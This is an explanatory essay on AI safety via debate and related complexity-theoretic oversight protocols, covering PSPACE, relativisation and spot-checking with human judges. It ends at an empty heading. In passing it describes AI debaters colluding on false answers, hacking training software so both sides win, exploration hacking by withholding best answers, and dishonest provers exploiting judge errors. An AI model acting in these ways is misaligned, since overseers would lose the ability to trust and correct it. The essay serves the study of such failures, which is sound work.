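A polynomial-time judge can also decide every problem in PSPACE without tossing coins or checking polynomials, if a second prover argues against the first. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI models this way for tasks so hard that a person cannot tell whether a model's answer is right, even with an explanation. Someone who cannot find the flaw in an answer may still recognise it when a second model points it out. If the criticism is also hard to judge, the first model can point out a flaw in it, and so on.

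### The game

A debate in their sense has two models and a human judge, and runs as follows:

1. Both models see a question and state their answers, which may be the same.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. The judge reads the exchange and decides which model said the most useful true thing.
4. The game is zero-sum, so one model's gain is the other's loss.

Suppose two models debate where someone should go on holiday. One proposes Alaska and the other proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side can add nothing that would change the judge's mind. A complete case for either place would have to cover every objection and every reply, but the judge hears only one line of argument. If both models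 always choose their strongest reply, the outcome of that line is evidence about all the others.

The debates train the models through self-play, in which a model improves by competing against a copy of itself, as Go programs have done. After training, a model can answer the question without a debate.

### The analogy with complexity classes

To see how much a judge could learn from such debates, Irving and colleagues replace the person with a polynomial-time algorithm H and give the models unlimited computing power. If H answers the question q alone, it can solve only problems in P. If one model supplies an answer with a supporting argument x, and H checks it, the problems are those in NP, and x is a certificate. Each further turn adds a quantifier:

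| Turns | The claim is right if | Class | Example of a claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | H(q) accepts | P | This assignment satisfies the formula |
| 1 | there exists x such that H(q, x) accepts | NP | Some assignment satisfies the formula |
| 2 | there exists x such that for all y, H(q, x, y) accepts | Σ₂ | The formula has a shorter equivalent |
| n (fixed) | the same, with n alternating quantifiers | Σₙ | |
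| Polynomially many | the same, with polynomially many | PSPACE | The first player can force a win in a game of polynomial length |

In the two-turn example, the first debater names a shorter formula, and the second wins by finding an assignment on which the two formulas have different values.

Each extra turn in a debate reaches another level of the polynomial hierarchy, probably larger than the last. With a coin-tossing verifier, adding a third or fourth message to a two-message conversation doesn't expand what the verifier can check.

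Irving and colleagues compare the first row to supervised learning, where a model copies answers that people can produce, and the second to reinforcement learning, where people reward answers they can check. They offer these only as analogies, and do not expect any trainable model to solve all of PSPACE. They argue that, in theory, the judge's limited ability need not limit what the models can learn to do.

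### Why debate reaches exactly PSPACE

The debater who defends a claim is the proponent, and the other debater is the opponent. A decision problem is in the class DEBATE if there is a polynomial-time judge for it such that the proponent can always win when the right answer is "yes" and the opponent can always win when it is "no".

Every problem in PSPACE translates into a quantified Boolean formula, so a debate about such formulas is enough to show that DEBATE contains PSPACE. The debaters go through the variables in order. The proponent chooses a value for each "there exists" variable, and the opponent chooses one for each "for all" variable. The judge then substitutes the values, and the proponent wins if the result is true.

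If the formula is true, the proponent can keep it true. At each "there exists", some value leaves the rest of the formula true, and the proponent picks it. At each "for all", both values leave the rest true, so it stays true whichever one the opponent picks. If the formula is false, the opponent can keep it false in the same way.

In a debate over the claim "for all x there exists y such that exactly one of x and y is true", the opponent chooses x first. The proponent then gives y the opposite value, and the judge confirms that exactly one variable is true. If the quantifiers are reversed, the claim is false. The proponent then has to choose y first, and the opponent wins by giving x the same value. Shamir's protocol needed three rounds of polynomials modulo 17 to prove the true version, whereas the debate takes two one-bit moves and the judge never errs.

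DEBATE also lies inside PSPACE, because the tree-searching algorithm for IP works for debates if it takes the minimum at the opponent's turns instead of the average at the verifier's. This change needs no extra memory.

### Unsatisfiability in one move

A claim that a formula is unsatisfiable has only universal quantifiers, because it means that every assignment makes the formula false. The proponent therefore has no moves. The opponent loses unless it shows a satisfying assignment.

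To refute the claim that (x or y) has no satisfying assignment, the opponent can set x to true and y to false, and the judge checks that this satisfies the formula. If the claim is about (x or y) and (not x) and (not y), the opponent loses because all four assignments fail. With 100 variables, the judge reads 100 bits, whereas sum-check takes 100 rounds and up to 27 kilobytes.

The debaters also need less power than a sum-check prover, which has to count satisfying assignments. An opponent that can only decide whether formulas are satisfiable can still find a satisfying assignment. It sets the first variable to true, checks whether the remaining formula is satisfiable, switches the variable to false if not, and moves on to the next variable.

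If one debater claims that a formula is unsatisfiable, the opponent can refute the claim with a satisfying assignment, which is a certificate the judge can check without trusting either debater. But the opponent's failure to produce one supports the claim only if the opponent would probably have found an assignment that existed. If the opponent always gave up, the judge would accept every formula as unsatisfiable.

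### How an opponent does the work of the coins

Irving and colleagues' example of counting primes makes the comparison with sum-check clearer. There are six primes below 16, but suppose the proponent claims seven. It must also give a count for each half of the range, and it claims four from 0 to 7 and three from 8 to 15. The first count is right, so the opponent challenges the second. The proponent now claims one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and the opponent challenges the count for 12 to 15. The proponent claims one prime in each of the pairs 12–13 and 14–15. The opponent picks 14–15, and the proponent has to name a prime there. It names 15, which the judge finds is 3 × 5.

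Narrowing a claim about the numbers up to 2¹⁰⁰ down to a single number takes 100 halvings, and the judge only has to add counts and test that one number. Sum-check merges the two halves into one claim about a random point, whereas debate lets an opponent that knows the true counts choose which half to check next.

Debaters can use the same halving to settle what state a deterministic computer simulation reaches after exponentially many steps. If the simulation involves chance, a dishonest proponent can choose the random events so that each step looks plausible but the result is very improbable. Irving and colleagues left this problem open. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) later gave protocols that handle randomness.

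### Earlier work on competing provers

The theorem is much older than its use in AI, and Irving and colleagues cite a textbook for the step from PSPACE to games. In *Alternation* (1981, with conference versions in 1976), Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer studied machines with "existential" branches, where at least one continuation must lead to acceptance, and "universal" branches, where all of them must. They proved that these machines can solve in polynomial time exactly the problems that ordinary machines can solve with polynomial memory. Feigenbaum's *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms* (1998) describes the same result as two all-powerful players arguing before a polynomial-time referee.

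Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995) already used the word "debate" in *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions*. They defined debates between two players and showed that, in a suitable format, a judge who tosses a few coins can settle any PSPACE problem by reading a fixed number of bits of the debate.

Uriel Feige, Adi Shamir and Moshe Tennenholtz introduced refereed games, in which the judge exchanges private messages with each prover. Feige and Joe Kilian showed that one round of messages gives exactly PSPACE, according to *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation* (Kol and Raz, 2014). Polynomially many rounds give EXP, the class of problems solvable in 2^(p(n)) steps for some polynomial p, which contains PSPACE and is probably larger. According to *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers*, the protocol for EXP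 turns formulas into polynomials, as the proof of IP = PSPACE does. Kol and Raz suggest using competing provers to check work sent to two cloud-computing companies. The customer can trust the result if at least one company is reliable, even without knowing which.

### What the judge has to trust

IP and DEBATE are the same class, but their soundness guarantees differ. An interactive proof is sound against every prover, so the verifier has to trust only its own coins. In a debate, soundness means that some strategy for the opponent defeats every defence of a false claim. It does not guarantee that an opponent playing a different strategy will defeat them.

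Repetition is also less useful in debate. A verifier that tosses fresh coins gets a new chance to catch a lie in each run, but an opponent that cannot find a flaw in one debate will probably miss it in later ones too. A different opponent may help, since only one has to find the flaw.

A single interactive proof can only establish that a claim is true, but a debate can also establish that it is false. When both debaters play optimally, the proponent loses only if its claim is false.

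Whether real debates work therefore depends on how the models behave. Irving and colleagues base their proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and say that only experiments can show where it holds. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object in *How to Avoid Debate* that debate also needs two equally able models with the right incentives, one of them truthful, and that this may be unrealistic.

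### Whether training leads to optimal play

The theorem assumes players that never miss a winning move. Irving and colleagues are optimistic that self-play can train strong debaters, mainly because it has succeeded in Go, chess and the video game Dota 2, but they know of no theory that explains why it should converge on optimal play. They warn that both models could learn to be honest and then forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, which would let one of them start lying and win. Training against a pool of earlier opponents sometimes prevents such cycles.

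Even near-optimal play might not be honest. Irving and colleagues hope that models close to the optimum would miss some arguments without trying to mislead, but they admit this is "far from a solid argument".

The protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) makes honesty a dominant strategy, meaning that it is each debater's best choice whatever the other does. An earlier protocol, prover-estimator debate, guarantees only that every dishonest strategy loses to some reply, but that reply may depend on the dishonest strategy in complicated ways. A dominant strategy should be easier to learn, since a model doesn't have to keep adjusting to its opponent.

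A debater could still withhold its best answers so that training never rewards them. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, calls this exploration hacking and lists finding a protocol that provably prevents it as an open problem. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) points out that a 2025 argument for the safety of debate-trained systems had to assume adequate exploration and convergence.

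### Whether the debaters are evenly matched

A model much stronger than its opponent could tell lies that the opponent cannot refute. Irving and colleagues reply that equal ability is easy to arrange, because the same network can play both sides. Speaking first or last may still be an advantage, but one can measure and correct for it, for example by holding two debates with the order swapped.

When a model debates itself, both debaters have the same blind spots. Irving and colleagues suggest letting each debater read the other's internal activations, the numbers a network computes on the way to its output. They argue that this would make intentional lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute. It would not expose an error that both debaters make without intending to deceive.

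Two equally able debaters can also have tasks of unequal difficulty. Consider a formula that only the secret key of a good cipher satisfies. A proponent can claim without any work that the formula is unsatisfiable, but an opponent would have to break the cipher to refute the claim. The theorem avoids this problem by giving the opponent unlimited computing power. Similarly, long arguments can contain flaws that neither debater can find.

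### Whether lying is harder than refuting

Refuting is easier than lying in one respect, because the opponent needs to find only one flaw while a liar has to defend every point. Irving and colleagues want judges to treat one refuted point as decisive, unlike in competitive debating, where debaters lose marks for leaving an argument unanswered. They acknowledge that a judge may find this unnatural and still believe a liar's more moving points.

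A losing debater can also try to avoid a clear result. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) presents a simple mathematical model of debate in which players have incentives to confuse the judge or to stall. Irving and colleagues address stalling by making debaters justify their ignorance. If a debater says that 100 moves are too few to settle a question, it must keep the question unsettled for 100 moves against an opponent that is trying to settle it.

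Arguments that combine many weak pieces of evidence are harder to handle, because a debate examines only one line of argument. One debater can summarise the evidence and let the other challenge any part of the summary. This works when the parts can be added together, as in the prime count, but Irving and colleagues do not know whether it works in general.

One objection to debate is that one model must be truthful. The rules do not force either model to lie, so both can give and defend the same true answer, but there is a danger that they will agree on a false one.

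### Whether the debaters could collude

Two models could mislead the judge indefinitely by giving the same false answer and never challenging it. A single prover has nobody to collude with, and the verifier is already designed to handle a prover that cheats as well as it can.

Debate discourages the two models from colluding by making their rewards zero-sum, so a model that breaks an agreement to lie and exposes the lie wins. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both models when both seem honest, but rejected the idea because the models could then earn reward by telling consistent lies. Playing many debates in a row gives them no reason to cooperate either, because whatever one model gains over the series, the other loses.

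This defence works only while the rewards stay zero-sum and the models act to maximise them. Irving and colleagues consider a model that hacks the training software so that both sides always win. The other model could win by reporting the attempt, but it would have no reason to do so once the hack succeeded.

### Whether the judge gets the last step right

The theorem also assumes a judge who never makes a mistake, and even a very rare mistake can matter. Suppose a judge checks assignments to an unsatisfiable formula with 100 variables and is wrong about just one of the 2¹⁰⁰. Random questions would almost never reach that assignment, but an opponent that knows the judge gets it wrong can present it and win.

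People make mistakes far more often. Irving and colleagues worry most about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion fits one's existing beliefs. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested several other biases. Each of 369 people read a debate about a detective story in which one AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, one side used extra length, jargon, fallacies or misleading early emphasis. These devices moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was right.

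The experiment shows that style can sway a judge, but it is a limited test of debate. Liu and colleagues kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect. They also left the other side's speeches unchanged, so no opponent pointed out the manipulation. *AI safety via debate* relies on the opponent to do this. By contrast, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate helped human judges correct their mistakes.

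Irving and colleagues suggest choosing better judges, training them, or taking a majority vote. If each judge is right 70 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right 78 per cent of the time. But AISI warns that human biases are highly correlated across judges, and a majority vote doesn't help when all three judges fall for the same trick.

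## Why the theorem breaks when the judge is a person, and what can replace it

The proof of IP = PSPACE needs an explicit formula, and nobody can write out a person's judgement as one. So even a person who never misjudges anything cannot replace the verifier in that proof. Complexity theorists can model the person as an oracle that answers yes-or-no questions, each given as a string of bits, such as the text of a contract. The prover and the verifier may both consult the oracle, but neither can see how it works, and it always gives the same answer to the same question.

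### Where sum-check fails

Suppose a company is drafting a contract with two optional clauses. Let x be 1 if the contract includes the first clause and y be 1 if it includes the second. Let O(x, y) be 1 if the company's lawyer would approve that version. A prover claims that the lawyer would reject all four versions. Sum-check ends by evaluating O at a random point such as (3, 5), but no version of the contract has x = 3, so the lawyer has nothing to judge.

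The verifier could try to extend the lawyer's answers to other numbers. Exactly one polynomial of degree 1 in each variable matches all four answers, and its value at (3, 5) is

8·O(0,0) − 10·O(0,1) − 12·O(1,0) + 15·O(1,1).

Every answer affects this value, so the verifier must ask about all four versions, after which it no longer needs a prover. With 100 optional clauses, it would have to ask about 2¹⁰⁰ versions. For an ordinary formula, the verifier avoids this by substituting the numbers into the formula's brackets. *A Relativizing MIP for BQP* (Aaronson, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the standard reason why sum-check does not relativise, meaning that it does not work with every oracle.

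The prover could state the value at (3, 5), but the verifier could not check it. Asking the lawyer to make up an answer would not help either, because soundness requires all such answers to lie on a single polynomial of low degree.

### Claims that no single prover can prove

One prover is too few, because Fortnow and Sipser's oracle rules out every interactive proof for some problem in coNP. The failure of sum-check is not enough to prove this, since some other protocol might avoid polynomials.

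The contract with 100 optional clauses shows why. Suppose the lawyer would reject all 2¹⁰⁰ versions, and an honest prover convinces the verifier of this with probability at least 2/3. If the verifier asks the lawyer about at most a million versions per run, at least one version has a probability below 10⁻²⁴ of being asked about.

Now suppose the lawyer would approve that one version, so the claim is false. A dishonest prover can send exactly the messages the honest prover would have sent if the lawyer rejected everything. The verifier can detect the difference only by asking about that version, which it is unlikely to do. It therefore still accepts with probability almost 2/3, although soundness allows at most 1/3.

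This defeats one verifier. To defeat all of them with a single oracle, we go through the possible verifiers in turn and add an exception for each, using longer and longer questions so that the exceptions do not interfere with each other. Using several provers who cannot communicate does not help the verifier, since they can all pretend that the exception does not exist.

IP and PSPACE differ with probability 1 even when the oracle is random rather than specially constructed. Chang and colleagues proved this in 1994, according to *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024). A random oracle's answer to each question is decided by a coin toss and never changes. People don't answer at random, but a protocol that assumes nothing about how a person judges would have to work for a random oracle too.

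### A quantum problem outside IP

The claim about the contract is hard because it covers so many versions. In September 2026, Bouland and colleagues constructed an oracle relative to which even a problem that a quantum computer solves quickly has no single-prover interactive proof. Without an oracle, BQP, the class of decision problems that quantum computers can solve in polynomial time with a small probability of error, lies inside PSPACE and therefore inside IP. Relative to this oracle, BQP is not contained in IP.

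Their problem, called Forrelation, concerns two functions f and g that assign +1 or −1 to every n-bit string. The oracle gives the value of either function at any string. The aim is to estimate

forr(f, g) = 2^(−3n/2) · Σ f(x)·(−1)^(x·y)·g(y),

where the sum runs over all pairs of strings and x·y is the number of positions in which both have a 1. This quantity lies between −1 and 1 and measures how closely f matches the Fourier transform of g. It is near 0 for two unrelated random functions. A quantum computer can query all the strings in superposition, so a few queries are enough to tell a strongly related pair from an unrelated one. An ordinary verifier sees a few individual values, which look like coin tosses in both cases.

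Bouland and colleagues show that a prover can't help by pointing out where to look. They use the tree of averages and maxima that gives a verifier's highest possible acceptance probability, and treat the value at the root as a function of the oracle's answers. This function is convex, because averages and maxima of straight-line functions are convex. They replace each maximum with a smooth approximation and then gradually change an unrelated pair of functions, f and g, into a related one. The correlation between any one value of f and any one value of g is only about 2^(−n/2), so on average, the best prover's chance of convincing the verifier differs between the two cases by an amount that shrinks exponentially with n.

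Two provers who cannot communicate can prove some claims that a single prover cannot. Earlier in 2026, Aaronson and colleagues proved that BQP lies inside MIP relative to every oracle, where MIP is the class of problems whose answers several such provers can prove to a polynomial-time verifier. Their proof uses an exponentially long text that describes the state of the quantum computer after each step. The text stores each state as a tree of probabilities, so the verifier can draw a random string with the right probability and look up its entry while reading only a small part of the text. The verifier then checks that the entry follows from the previous state. If the step was a query to the oracle, this check takes one ordinary query.

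The text is too long to send, so the provers answer questions about it. The verifier asks one prover for all the entries it needs to read, asks the other for just one of them, and compares the answers. The second prover does not know what the first was asked, so the two can only be sure of agreeing if they answer from a text fixed in advance. A single prover sees the whole conversation and can adapt the text to each new question. Bouland and colleagues give this difference as the reason their bound does not extend to several provers.

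Together, the two results give the first oracle relative to which IP and MIP differ. Fortnow recalls on the blog Computational Complexity that he asked for such an oracle on page 40 of his 1989 doctoral thesis.

*EQP ⊆ IP Does Not Relativize* (Oral and Podder, 2026) extends the failure to quantum algorithms that never make a mistake. In this version, forr(f, g) is exactly 1/2 or −1/2. A standard one-query test gives a particular outcome with probability p = (1 + forr(f, g))/2, which is 3/4 or 1/4. Amplitude amplification then changes p to p(3 − 4p)², which is 0 or 1. The quantum computer therefore always gets the right answer with three queries, while an ordinary verifier with one prover still fails.

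### Why debate survives any oracle

In a debate about the 2¹⁰⁰ contracts, the opponent names the version that the lawyer would approve, and the judge settles the matter by asking the lawyer one question about that version.

The general proof that DEBATE equals PSPACE works the same way. A computation with polynomial memory still translates into a quantified formula when it can question the oracle. The debaters choose only a 0 or a 1 for each variable, so the question the judge then puts to the oracle is always one that a person could answer. In the other direction, an algorithm that searches the tree of possible debates can consult the oracle whenever the judge would. The theorem therefore holds relative to every oracle.

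The debate establishes the answer that follows from the person's judgements, including any wrong ones. If the lawyer would misread a clause, the misreading counts as correct under the theorem. The theorem also assumes that the lawyer's answer depends only on the question, not on which debater asked it or how. The experiments on biased judges suggest that people's answers often do depend on these things.

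### The rule that safety results should relativise

AISI's alignment team has turned this contrast into a rule that an interactive proof result "must relativize" to be relevant to AI safety, as quoted by Chen and colleagues.

AISI presents the rule as a heuristic, partly because it has no exact definition of a non-relativising result. Someone may also find a useful application that breaks the rule, which would be welcome because non-relativising techniques are often stronger. The rule is meant for people and other judges whose workings nobody can write out, not for verifiers that are explicit programs. Following it is also not sufficient, because a single oracle can represent the limits of human judgement but not those of the AI models, which AISI's researchers represent with a second oracle.

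Following the rule changes what a verifier needs, as a comparison by AISI shows:

| Class of claims | Without an oracle | With any oracle |
|---|---|---|
| PSPACE | One prover | Two competing provers |
| NEXP | Two provers who may collude but cannot communicate | Two competing provers who can also question each other |
| RE | Two such provers who share entangled quantum particles | Two competing provers with pointers into a table of unlimited size |

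NEXP is like NP, except that the certificates may be exponentially long and the verifier may take exponential time to check them. Its standard hardest problem is to decide whether an exponentially long formula, described by a small circuit, is satisfiable. Even writing down a satisfying assignment would take exponential time.

Two provers who cannot communicate can share such an assignment while the verifier questions them separately. Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved in 1990 that a verifier can check every problem in NEXP this way, so MIP = NEXP. Theorists believe that NEXP is larger than PSPACE, and if so, several provers can prove more than a single prover can, even without an oracle. But the proof encodes the assignment as a polynomial and tests it at random points, so it fails for oracles in the same way as sum-check.

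Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano's cross-examination, proposed in 2020, avoids polynomials. It is a debate in which each side can put questions to separate copies of the other, and no copy knows what the others were asked. Take the unsatisfiable formula

(x or y) and (x or not y) and (not x or y) and (not x or not y).

A proponent who claims that the formula is satisfiable could defend any single clause by choosing x and y to suit it. In a cross-examination, the opponent names a clause, one copy of the proponent gives the value of x, and another gives the value of y. Neither copy knows which clause is in dispute, so their answers amount to one fixed assignment. If both copies would answer "true", the opponent wins by naming the last clause, which those values make false.

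The same method works when the formula has exponentially many clauses. The judge uses the small circuit to find which variables the disputed clause contains, asks for their values, and checks that one clause. If the circuit consults an oracle, the judge can consult that oracle too.

It is easy to run copies of an AI model that share no memory, since one can run the model again without showing it the earlier exchange. But cross-examination requires a stronger assumption about the provers' motives than MIP does. MIP is sound even if both provers conspire to cheat, while cross-examination needs an opponent who tries to win and can find the broken clause.

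The last row of the table comes from MIP* = RE, a 2020 theorem that two provers who share quantum entanglement can prove any "yes" answer a computer would eventually find, however long it took.

### How many judgements a single prover can save

These theorems allow the judge a polynomial number of questions, but the exact number matters to an overseer who has to pay a person for each answer. For example, a computation might need 10,000 human judgements, and the overseer would like a prover to establish its result using only a few hundred.

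Barbara and colleagues proved that for every running time t, there is a t-step computation with a random oracle that no verifier can check using a number of questions to the oracle that grows more slowly than t. This holds however long the verifier talks with the prover. It also holds for interactive arguments, which only have to be sound against provers that run in polynomial time.

To see why, take a computation that asks t questions and reports whether the number of "yes" answers is odd. Suppose the number is even, but a prover claims it is odd. The prover picks one question at random, pretends that its answer was the opposite, and otherwise behaves honestly. The claim would be true if that one answer were different, so the verifier accepts with probability at least 2/3 unless it asks the altered question. A verifier that asks q questions will ask the altered one with probability at most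 q/t, so the prover succeeds with probability at least 2/3 − q/t. Soundness requires this to be at most 1/3, so q must be at least t/3. If the computation asks 10,000 questions, the verifier must ask at least 3,334 of them.

Debate protocols with efficient debaters rely on an honest opponent to point out the altered answer, which would remove the difficulty. Chen and colleagues look for conditions under which one prover is enough.

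### Spot-checking a robust computation

The odd-or-even computation is as fragile as possible, because any single wrong answer can change the result. Chen and colleagues call a computation ε-robust if its output stays the same even when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. If a wrong answer changes which questions come next, the computation continues with the new questions, and the limit applies to the total number of wrong answers.

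Suppose an AI model has written a million replies to customers, and a company wants to know whether a human reviewer would approve at least 60 per cent of them. If the true share is never between 59 and 61 per cent, this computation is 1 per cent robust. Chen and colleagues' simplest protocol would then run as follows:

1. The prover writes down all million questions and answers and sends the verifier a short fingerprint of the list.
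2. The prover proves that it knows a list that has this fingerprint and leads to the claimed result.
3. The verifier picks 2/ε positions in the list at random, which is 200 when ε is 1 per cent.
4. The prover reveals the entries at those positions and shows that they match the fingerprint.
5. The verifier puts the 200 questions to the reviewer and rejects if any answer differs from the list.

The fingerprint comes from a hash tree. A hash function turns any data into a short string, and a good one makes it infeasible to find two inputs with the same output. The prover hashes each entry, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until one string, the fingerprint, is left. To reveal one entry out of a million, it sends that entry and the 20 hashes needed to recompute the fingerprint. It could not change the entry afterwards without finding two inputs with the same hash. For the second step, a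 method Joe Kilian published in 1992 gives a proof much shorter than the list.

If at most 1 per cent of the listed answers are wrong, robustness guarantees that the result is right. If more than 1 per cent are wrong, the probability that all 200 checks miss them is below 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13.4 per cent. With 1,000 checks, it falls to about 1 in 23,000. The number of checks needed depends on ε but not on the length of the list, even for a billion answers.

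The prover reduces the number of judgements the company needs. Without one, the company could estimate the approval rate from a random sample, but it would need roughly 2,900 judgements to separate 59 from 61 per cent with a 13 per cent chance of error. The sample size grows as 1/ε², whereas the number of spot checks with a prover grows as 1/ε.

### Doing without cryptography

The fingerprint protects only against provers that cannot break the hash function. Chen and colleagues also give protocols that are sound against provers with unlimited computing power. These use an interactive proof of proximity, in which the verifier reads only a few positions of a long input. Because it reads so little, the verifier is guaranteed to reject an input only if it differs from every valid one in at least a fraction ε of positions.

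In this case the input is the list of true questions and answers. If the prover's claim is false, robustness means the true list is far from every list that would support the claim, so the proof of proximity should expose the false claim. But the verifier does not have the list and must ask the prover for the entries it wants to read. The prover could supply entries containing convenient questions that never arose in the computation.

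If no question depends on an earlier answer, the verifier can prevent this with an ordinary interactive proof that the revealed questions are the right ones. That proof doesn't involve the oracle, because the instance alone determines the questions. The verifier then asks the person the same questions to check the answers.

Questions often depend on earlier answers. A reviewer might first decide whether a passage is ambiguous and then consider how a court would interpret it. To check a second-level question, the verifier has to run another proof of proximity on the first-level answers. That proof guarantees only that the second-level question follows from some list of answers close to the true one. There may be many such lists, and the prover could choose among them after seeing which answers the verifier will read.

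Checksums remove this freedom. At the start, the prover sends a checksum for each level, a short summary of the answers computed so that no two lists close to the true one share it. Suppose a list contains 1,000 yes/no answers. The prover could write the positions of all the "yes" answers in binary and add them without carrying, which gives a ten-bit checksum. Any two lists that differ in one or two places have different checksums, so at most one list within a single change of the truth can match the one the prover sent. Chen and colleagues use a similar but stronger code, which tolerates changes to a fraction ε of the answers. With the checksums fixed, each proof of proximity refers to one specific list.

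Their protocols need the following numbers of questions to the oracle. A false claim passes with probability at most 2^(−σ), and d is the number of levels of dependent questions.

| Computation | Sound against | Questions to the oracle | For ε = 1% |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Robust, with no dependent questions | Any prover | O(σ/ε) | 100σ |
| Robust, with d levels of questions | Any prover | Õ(σd/ε) | 100σd |
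| Robust, with any dependence | Polynomial-time provers | O(1/ε) | 100 |
| Any, with a low-degree oracle | Polynomial-time provers | 1 | 1 |

O omits constant factors, Õ also omits logarithms, and the last column leaves out both. The constant in the third row is 2, which gives the 200 checks above. For an error of about one in a thousand, σ is 10, so three levels of questions would take 3,000 judgements before constants and logarithms. The first two protocols also require much more computing from the verifier, because its running time includes a term proportional to ε times the total number of questions, though a computer does this work, not the person.

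### Whether human judgement is robust

Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural assumption when the oracle is a person. People make mistakes, so a result that would change with one answer does not mean much. Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy, such as rephrasing a question or taking the majority answer from several people, could make many tasks robust.

The assumption suits averages, such as the approval rate for customer replies, but is much less suited to searches for rare faults. Suppose a contract has 500 passages and is acceptable only if a lawyer would approve every one. A single wrong answer can hide a harmful passage, so ε must be below 1/500. The protocol then needs more than 1,000 spot checks, so it would be quicker for the lawyer to read the whole contract.

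Majority voting does not solve this problem. If three lawyers judge each of the 500 passages, a dishonest prover has to falsify two of the 1,500 answers to change the verdict on one passage. That is 0.13 per cent of the answers, compared with 0.2 per cent when one lawyer judges each passage. Voting helps against random mistakes, but a prover can put its false answers wherever they do the most damage.

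Barbara and colleagues' theorem also rules out any cleverer form of redundancy that works for every task. If a method could make every computation 1 per cent robust, a verifier could check any of them with a few hundred questions. Robustness therefore has to come from the particular task or from some regularity in the person's judgements.

The protocols also require an honest prover to know exactly what the person would say. An AI model would normally have to predict this, since the protocols are meant to avoid asking the person everything. If its predictions are right 99.9 per cent of the time, 200 checks will find a mismatch in 18 per cent of runs, causing the verifier to reject a true claim. People are also inconsistent. If a reviewer gives a different answer on 5 per cent of second readings, even a list of the reviewer's own earlier answers would almost never pass 200 checks.

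A verifier could allow some mismatches and make more checks. But it cannot tell an honest disagreement from a lie, so the task would have to be robust to both together. If a reviewer is inconsistent 5 per cent of the time, ε would have to be above 5 per cent.

No experiment has yet shown which realistic oversight tasks are robust enough, and Chen and colleagues list this as an open question. Another open question concerns tasks that nobody knows how to do. Their verifier needs a description of the computation, including which questions to ask and how to combine the answers, and lacks only the time to carry it out. An overseer judging whether a new research plan is sound may have no such description.

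### Oracles with more structure

The method in the last row of the table needs only one question to the oracle, but the oracle O must be a low-degree polynomial that can be evaluated at any point of a finite field. The prover commits to two polynomials, G and F, where G(i) is the computation's i-th question and F(i) is the answer. If the answers are right, F(z) equals O(G(z)) for every z in the field. The verifier picks a random z, gets F(z) and G(z) from the prover, and asks the oracle for O(G(z)) to compare with F(z). As in sum-check, even one wrong answer would almost certainly make the comparison fail.

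This protocol does not suit a person, who cannot answer at such points, just as the lawyer could not judge a contract with x = 3. Chen and colleagues intend it for databases, because any table of yes/no entries extends to a low-degree polynomial. However, that polynomial's value at a random point generally depends on every entry, so someone the verifier trusts would have to process the whole database to provide it.

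Another approach requires the oracle to sign its answers. A digital signature lets anyone with a public key check that a message came from the holder of the matching secret key. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026), the prover collects a signed answer to every question the computation requires. It then gives a short proof that it has a complete record in which all the signatures are valid and the computation accepts. The verifier does not have to question the oracle, and the computation can be as fragile as the odd-or-even count.

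Chiesa and colleagues designed this protocol for confidential data. In one of their examples, an employer wants to know whether an employee is fit to work at heights, and the answer depends on a doctor's judgement of medical records that the employer should not see. Their protocol can prove the conclusion without revealing anything else about the records. They also show that this is impossible for some computations if the oracle does not sign. A verifier who must put the question to the oracle has to know any data the question contains. Adding a second prover does not help, because the data must also be kept private from that prover.

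Signatures require trust in the signer instead of trust in an opponent or in the robustness of the task. They suit a laboratory that signs its test results or secure hardware that runs a program. They do not reduce human judgement, because the person has to answer every question and sign each answer before the prover can begin.

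## How much work debate asks of the debaters and the judge

The proof that debate covers all of PSPACE assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, which no AI model has. In a debate about a quantified formula with 100 variables, each move is a single bit, but working out which bit keeps a true formula true could require searching an enormous number of assignments. A model that defends the truth but can't complete the search may lose to a dishonest opponent. The theorem also requires only that the judge run in polynomial time, which could still mean asking a person millions of questions.

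### Checking delegated computations

*Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017; first presented in 2008) studies how much work the prover and verifier must do when there is only one prover. The verifier has handed a calculation to a stronger but untrusted machine. SETI@home, for example, sends radio-telescope data to volunteers' computers, and a volunteer could falsely report that a batch contains no signal. The verifier could carry out any polynomial-time computation itself, so a proof is useful only if checking is much faster than computing. Goldreich's *On doubly-efficient interactive proof systems* therefore calls a proof system doubly-efficient if the honest prover needs only polynomial time and the verifier needs almost linear time, little more than it takes to read the input.

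Goldwasser and colleagues achieve this for computations that a circuit of size s and depth d can perform, where the depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. The prover's time is polynomial in s, and the verifier's is n·poly(d, log s), so the verifier saves the most time when the circuit is large but shallow. Unlike Shamir's protocol, theirs has an efficient honest prover, and soundness still holds against a cheating prover with unlimited time. But the protocol relies on sum-check, so it can't check a computation that requires asking a person questions.

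### Settling a dispute at a single step

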